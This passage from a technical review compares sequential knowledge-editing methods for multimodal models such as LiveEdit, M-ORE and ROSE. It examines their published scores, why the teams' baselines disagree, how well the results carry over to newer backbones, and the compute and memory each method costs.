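M-ORE never runs out of room for new edits, because it penalizes changes along used directions without blocking them. But each layer has only 512 directions on LLaVA-1.5 and 128 on BLIP-2, so it cannot fully separate more edits than that. The published editing scores stop at 100 edits, below both limits. At λ = 2,000, it would take about a million unit-length edits, spread evenly over 512 directions, to halve the step size. M-ORE could therefore keep accepting new edits long after it could no longer keep old ones fully separate, whereas a full ROSE layer would preserve its stored directions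 and block new edits.

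## Which methods hold up outside their own tests, and what do they cost?

LiveEdit, M-ORE, ScopeEdit and ROSE each did well in the paper that introduced them. LiveEdit has the most outside evidence, because two other teams have tested it on sequences of 100 edits. Li and colleagues, who designed M-ORE, have tested it twice, and the results for ROSE also come from its designers.

### LiveEdit in other teams' tests

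*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* is the more independent of the two checks. It reports that its own editor, LDKE, collapsed within ten successive edits, while LiveEdit's scores hardly changed through 100. Favourable tuning is unlikely to explain this result, since it makes the paper's own method look bad.

Li and colleagues tested LiveEdit against M-ORE and later reprinted those scores when they introduced ScopeEdit. The table gives the average of the five usual measures after 100 edits. The first column of scores comes from Chen and colleagues, who designed LiveEdit.

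| Backbone and dataset | LiveEdit, own paper | LiveEdit, rerun | M-ORE, own paper | M-ORE, rerun for ScopeEdit | ScopeEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, E-VQA | 94.69 | 92.02 | 92.56 | 93.77 | 95.11 |
| BLIP-2, E-IC | 86.15 | 80.60 | 82.49 | 87.28 | 93.01 |
| LLaVA-1.5, E-VQA | 94.21 | 91.28 | 93.07 | 90.10 | 92.57 |
| LLaVA-1.5, E-IC | 84.62 | 83.66 | 90.73 | 90.61 | 93.42 |

In its own paper, M-ORE beats the LiveEdit rerun in all four tests, by 0.54 points on BLIP-2 questions, 1.89 on BLIP-2 captions, 1.79 on LLaVA-1.5 questions and 7.07 on LLaVA-1.5 captions. M-ORE would lose the first three tests against the LiveEdit scores that Chen and colleagues published, and win the last by 6.11 points. M-ORE also trails the LiveEdit rerun on LLaVA-1.5 questions in its second set of runs. Its lead is large in every comparison only on LLaVA-1.5 captions.

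Even that lead is weak evidence of better retention. On LLaVA-1.5 captions, LiveEdit's reliability was 18 points below M-ORE's after one edit and 16 points below after 100, so LiveEdit started lower but lost slightly less reliability as edits accumulated.

M-ORE's average fell further than LiveEdit's between 1 and 100 edits in all four tests. On BLIP-2 questions, M-ORE lost 6.39 points and LiveEdit lost 1.95. If each editor lost as much between 100 and 1,000 edits as it did between 10 and 100, LiveEdit would lead at 1,000 edits on both BLIP-2 datasets, the two would be about level on LLaVA-1.5 questions, and M-ORE would still lead on LLaVA-1.5 captions. This is a projection from short sequences, and it can't be checked for M-ORE, which has no published editing scores at 1,000 edits. LiveEdit has published scores at that length, and its average on BLIP-2 questions fell by only one more point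 between 100 and 1,000 edits.

### ROSE and LiveEdit after 1,000 edits

Song and colleagues tested ROSE on 1,000 edits, but they copied the LiveEdit scores from Chen and colleagues instead of running LiveEdit themselves. The scores are averages of five measures.

| Backbone and dataset | LiveEdit | ROSE | ROSE's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, VLKEB | 91.79 | 92.18 | 0.39 |
| LLaVA-1.5, E-VQA | 92.76 | 90.35 | −2.41 |
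| LLaVA-1.5, E-IC | 79.92 | 88.56 | 8.64 |
| MiniGPT-4, VLKEB | 93.70 | 88.53 | −5.17 |
| MiniGPT-4, E-VQA | 92.90 | 87.96 | −4.94 |
| MiniGPT-4, E-IC | 84.75 | 87.12 | 2.37 |

LiveEdit has a higher average than ROSE in three of the six tests, although Song and colleagues conclude that ROSE consistently outperforms existing editors. On E-VQA with LLaVA-1.5, ROSE answers more of the exact edited questions correctly (97.59 against 92.93) but fewer of the reworded ones (80.85 against 90.16). On VLKEB with MiniGPT-4, ROSE changes 13% of the answers about unrelated images, while LiveEdit changes none.

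LiveEdit's average after 100 edits differed by 0.96 to 5.55 points between the two teams, which gives a rough measure of how large a gap must be to be meaningful. Only one of ROSE's six gaps, the 8.64 points on LLaVA-1.5 captions, exceeds that range. DSCA's advantage over LiveEdit at 1,000 edits, about 2.5 points on E-VQA and 4.5 on VLKEB, also falls within it, and Das and Jena likewise used published LiveEdit scores.

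M-ORE, ScopeEdit and ROSE, which come from two separate teams, all beat LiveEdit on LLaVA-1.5 captions by more than this range. This is the best-supported ranking among the purpose-built editors. A plausible cause is that all three fit the caption by gradient, whereas LiveEdit's generator produces a small expert in one pass.

### Why don't the baselines agree?

The older editors' scores differ far more between teams. The next table shows the average of five measures after 100 edits, first from Chen and colleagues and then from Li and colleagues.

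| Editor | BLIP-2, E-VQA | BLIP-2, E-IC | LLaVA-1.5, E-VQA | LLaVA-1.5, E-IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 54.9, 38.9 | 56.9, 71.3 | 70.3, 71.4 | 72.1, 66.9 |
| FT-M | 50.4, 60.0 | 56.9, 58.2 | 69.3, 76.1 | 68.0, 67.2 |
| MEND | 42.4, 34.1 | 13.5, 20.2 | 1.5, 28.0 | 67.8, 11.4 |
| SERAC | 67.2, 77.8 | 39.7, 63.0 | 65.4, 70.6 | 44.4, 60.6 |
| LiveEdit | 94.7, 92.0 | 86.2, 80.6 | 94.2, 91.3 | 84.6, 83.7 |

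LiveEdit ranks first in every column of both teams' results, but the order of the methods below it differs. On BLIP-2 captions, for instance, SERAC is well behind FT-M in one set of results and ahead of it in the other. Even when the averages agree, the scores behind them can differ widely. FT-M's two averages for LLaVA-1.5 captions are within a point of each other, although its reliability differs by 25 points and its image locality by 65.

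The two teams' results differ most for MEND. After 100 E-VQA edits to LLaVA-1.5, both find that almost every edit has failed, with a reliability of 2.22 in one paper and 1.09 in the other. But Chen and colleagues report a text locality of 0.21, which means the model has lost nearly all its original answers, while Li and colleagues report 75.33, which means it has kept three-quarters of them.

The definitions are an obvious suspect, because Li and colleagues' locality formula uses the previous model as its reference instead of the original.

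This can't be the whole explanation. After a single edit, the original model and the previous model are the same, yet MEND's text locality is already 91.02 in one paper and 74.82 in the other. The published scores also don't quite follow the formula, which averages over all steps. For captions on LLaVA-1.5, MEND's image locality was 100.00 after one edit, which alone would contribute 10 points to a ten-step average, but Li and colleagues report 8.33 after ten edits. Unless the two runs began with different edits, Li and colleagues must have calculated the score differently. Comparing only the last two models in the sequence would fit the figures.

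Training could account for the rest. MEND depends on a network that each team trains itself, and the settings vary widely. Chen and colleagues allowed up to 200,000 training steps with a learning rate of 0.0001. The LDKE tests used 30,000 steps on BLIP-2 with a learning rate one hundredth as large. Li and colleagues say they aligned MEND with the earlier protocols but don't list its training settings.

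Even plain fine-tuning is sensitive to such choices. For one E-VQA edit to BLIP-2, FT-L's reliability is 52.86 in Chen and colleagues' tests and 100.00 in Li and colleagues'. Chen and colleagues take 25 steps with a learning rate of 0.001. In the LDKE paper, a single step with a learning rate of 0.00001 was enough for 100% reliability on BLIP-2, though on a different dataset. Both papers used optimisers from the Adam family, which move each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so Chen and colleagues' settings can move a weight up to 2,500 times as far and may overshoot. A new editor that beats a badly tuned FT-L may not beat a well-tuned one.

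### Do the results carry over to newer models?

An editing method that works well on BLIP-2 may do much worse on other models. In the LDKE paper's single-edit tests on FGVEdit, the memory-based editor MSCKE had a reliability of 99.13 on BLIP-2, 52.00 on Gemma 3 and 68.00 on InternVL3.5. Fine-tuning the visual side scored 99.68 on BLIP-2 but 18.00 on Gemma 3. The dataset matters as well as the model, since MSCKE scored 95.32 on Gemma 3 with VLKEB edits.

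Chen and colleagues' own tests of LiveEdit cover only LLaVA-1.5, BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4. The LDKE paper's result tables for Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5 do not include LiveEdit.

After 100 caption edits, M-ORE averaged 89.50 across five measures on Qwen2-VL and 89.97 on Qwen3-VL, close to its 90.73 on LLaVA-1.5. When Li and colleagues ran both M-ORE and ScopeEdit on the two Qwen models, ScopeEdit scored a few points higher. Those tests included no editor from another team. Song and colleagues ran ROSE through 1,000 VLKEB edits on Qwen2-VL and on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. The plotted scores look similar to those on the smaller LLaVA, but these tests included no other editor.

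No published test compares LiveEdit, M-ORE and ROSE on the same long sequence of edits to a model newer than LLaVA-1.5. CulturalBind would have suited such a comparison, since it uses real corrections with Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, but Nikandrou and colleagues tested only general editors on it, not those built for long multimodal sequences. ReasonEdit has the longest run on a recent model, with more than 5,000 edits to Qwen3-VL, but Qiu and colleagues likewise compared it with general editors.

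### What an edit costs

The next table lists what the methods require to edit the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. The teams used different graphics processors, so small differences in time mean little. The third column shows the measured time multiplied by 1,000.

| Editor | Time per edit | Time for 1,000 edits | Memory growth | Extra work per query | Training before the first edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
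| LiveEdit | 0.32 s (A800) | 5 minutes | 160 KB per edit | Search the store, then run the matching experts | About 2 days |
| M-ORE | 0.89 s (H20) | 15 minutes | None | None once the change is in the weights | None |
| ScopeEdit | 0.93 s (H20) | 16 minutes | None | None once the change is in the weights | None |
| ROSE | 1.3–1.7 s (RTX 4090) | 22 minutes | About 224 KB per edit | Search the store, then run the copied matrix if the gate opens | None |
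| FT-L | 1.43 s (H20) | 24 minutes | None | None | None |

LiveEdit makes the fastest edits but needs two days of preparation on one A800, and each new backbone needs its own training run. It saves 0.57 seconds per edit compared with M-ORE, so it would take about 300,000 edits to save as much computing time as the preparation uses. That is a reason to choose M-ORE for a model that is likely to be replaced soon. Like M-ORE, AlphaEdit needs no trained network, but it took 88 seconds per edit in Li and colleagues' measurements, or about a day for 1,000 edits.

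LiveEdit adds an expert for each edit, and Chen and colleagues report that each expert takes 160 KB. A thousand edits therefore need about 160 MB, and a million would need about 160 GB. The reported size is consistent with the published settings. Each expert has two matrices with four rows of 4,096 numbers, or 32,768 numbers in total. It also needs an image feature and a question feature for routing, which add 8,192 numbers if each feature consists of four vectors of 1,024 numbers, as the settings suggest. At four bytes each, the resulting 40,960 numbers take 163,840 bytes, which is exactly 160 KB.

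**M-ORE's memory** stays constant as edits accumulate, at about 224 MB before counting the projector. For each of the seven language layers it edits, it stores the frozen directions (512 × 11,008 numbers), the adjustable matrix (4,096 × 512) and the record of past edits (512 × 512). Across all seven layers, that is 56 million numbers, assuming four bytes each. LiveEdit's store reaches the same size only after about 1,400 edits.

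Memory does not limit ROSE. Its memory use rose by 224 MB, from 16,782 MB after one edit to 17,006 MB after 1,000. At that rate, it would grow by about 1.2 GB by around 5,500 edits, when ROSE's protected directions would fill the layer.

Li and colleagues also compare how the methods' complexity grows with the number of edits, t. In their table, d is the length of a key, r is the number of directions M-ORE can write in, L is the number of edited layers, and d_out is the length of a layer's output.

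| Type of editor | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| M-ORE | L · d_out · r² | L · d_out · r |
| Locate-then-edit, such as ROME | d³, or d² with stored results | d² |
| Projection away from all past keys | d · t² | d · t |
| Outside memory or experts | t, or log t with an index | t × size of one item |
| Plain fine-tuning of a low-rank update | L · d_out · r | L · d_out · r |

For LLaVA-1.5, M-ORE's formula gives 7 × 4,096 × 512², or about 7.5 billion multiplications, while a d³ step for a single layer takes 1.3 trillion. But the table leaves out the gradient calculation, which every method that changes weights needs and which requires passing the image and question through the whole model. M-ORE avoids the d³ step, but its total time depends mostly on work that fine-tuning also does.

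According to the derivation in the appendix, the entry for outside memories is the time needed to find the right item when a question arrives, although it is listed under time per edit. Making a new LiveEdit expert takes 0.32 seconds however many already exist.

That search adds little computation at this scale. Comparing a question with 8,192 routing numbers for each of 1,000 edits takes about 8 million multiplications, whereas running one token through a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 7 billion. LiveEdit would run short of memory long before the search became slow.

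Projection also does better in practice than its entry suggests. ROSE, a projection method, took slightly less time per edit as edits accumulated, falling from 1.67 seconds at the start to 1.31 over 1,000 edits. The part of the editing time that grows with the number of edits was still small, and ROSE stops training an edit as soon as its loss is low enough, so some edits take fewer steps than others. Its time per query was 1.00 seconds after one edit, 1.18 after ten and 1.13 after 1,000. Song and colleagues give no time for the unedited model, so the delay ROSE adds is unknown, but it doesn't seem to grow with the store.

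### Would fine-tuning or retrieval do as well?

Fine-tuning one correction at a time isn't clearly faster than other methods. FT-L took 60% longer per edit than M-ORE on the same hardware, because it repeats its gradient step up to 25 times while M-ORE takes only one. Plain fine-tuning also performed worse in Song and colleagues' own comparison, averaging 50.77 over the five measures after 1,000 VLKEB edits, compared with 92.18 for ROSE.

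A fairer alternative would be to train on all the corrections together, perhaps mixed with ordinary data to protect other abilities. Another is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers it generates. The papers on LiveEdit, M-ORE, ScopeEdit, ROSE and LDKE don't compare their editors with either approach. The nearest evidence is from CulturalBind, where the model forgot early edits about as badly with DPO preference training as with FT-L. It is therefore still unclear whether sequential editing is better for someone who can wait a week and make a thousand corrections at once.

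The LDKE paper tested retrieval more directly by comparing IKE, which works through the prompt alone, with other editors on single VLKEB edits to two fairly recent models.

| Model and editor | Reliability | Image locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, fine-tuning the language model | 100.00 | 33.03 | 21.34 |
| Gemma 3, IKE | 99.60 | 12.82 | 43.88 |
| Gemma 3, LDKE | 96.77 | 99.12 | 45.21 |
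| InternVL3.5, fine-tuning the language model | 100.00 | 18.26 | 1.33 |
| InternVL3.5, IKE | 95.54 | 18.86 | 13.70 |
| InternVL3.5, LDKE | 97.78 | 99.78 | 18.62 |

The portability scores show that models reason more easily with a fact in the prompt than with one fine-tuned into their weights. IKE, which puts facts in the prompt, can also generalise well after many edits, but its locality is weak. After 100 edits on BLIP-2 captions, Li and colleagues found that IKE had an image generality of 84.30, compared with 60.08 for M-ORE and 61.95 for LiveEdit, but an image locality of only 11.93. On LLaVA-1.5 questions, however, its reliability was 50.00 after one edit and 38.87 after 100.

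IKE's high generality and low locality may have the same source. IKE normally receives the relevant edit along with the question. If the tests supplied the edit with every question, the model never had to find the right one, and it saw an irrelevant correction with every unrelated question. A deployed system would have to search for the relevant edit, and could leave the prompt unchanged when nothing matched. VICE, the prompt-based editor from Wang and colleagues, works this way and, with the help of a trained network, kept its high image locality through 1,000 edits.

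Prompting moves the computation from the edit to the query. Storing a correction takes almost no time, but the LDKE tests gave IKE 32 worked examples for each question, and the model has to process them every time. This adds little computation overall if people rarely ask about the correction. If it comes up thousands of times a day, changing the weights is more efficient, because the change takes less than a second once and adds nothing to later queries.
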